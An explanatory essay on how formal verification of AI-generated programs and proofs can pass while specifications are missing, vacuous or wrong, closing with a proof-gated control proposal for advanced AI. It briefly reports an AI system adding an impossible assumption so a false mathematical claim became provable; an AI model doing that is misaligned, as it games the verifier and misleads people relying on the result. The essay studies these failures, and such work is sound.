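A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is missing or wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition that the result had to meet. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that the programs produce correct results. The study also doesn't show whether the model could write such conditions, because the earlier system's instructions had not asked for them.

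In their own system, every verified program had to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of the programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. The verifier will accept a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

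*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system was asked to translate the false claim that the answer is 51, and it added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A specification can also describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data storage system, keeps copies of its data consistent, it essentially returned a published description of the general method. In tests of leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

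People therefore still have to read something, but it can be much shorter than the program or the proof. Good tools also help. The company Succinct had Claude verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

For advanced AI, the specification may be the hardest part to write, because a goal like "give good medical advice" lacks the precise meaning of "never crash." Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with goals that are easier to state, such as preventing anyone from entering a computer system without valid credentials. They also propose keeping the neural network but requiring it to prove that each action it recommends satisfies a set of safety rules before secure hardware carries it out. People would need to read only the rules,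 but the rules would have to define harm in terms of things the hardware can measure.
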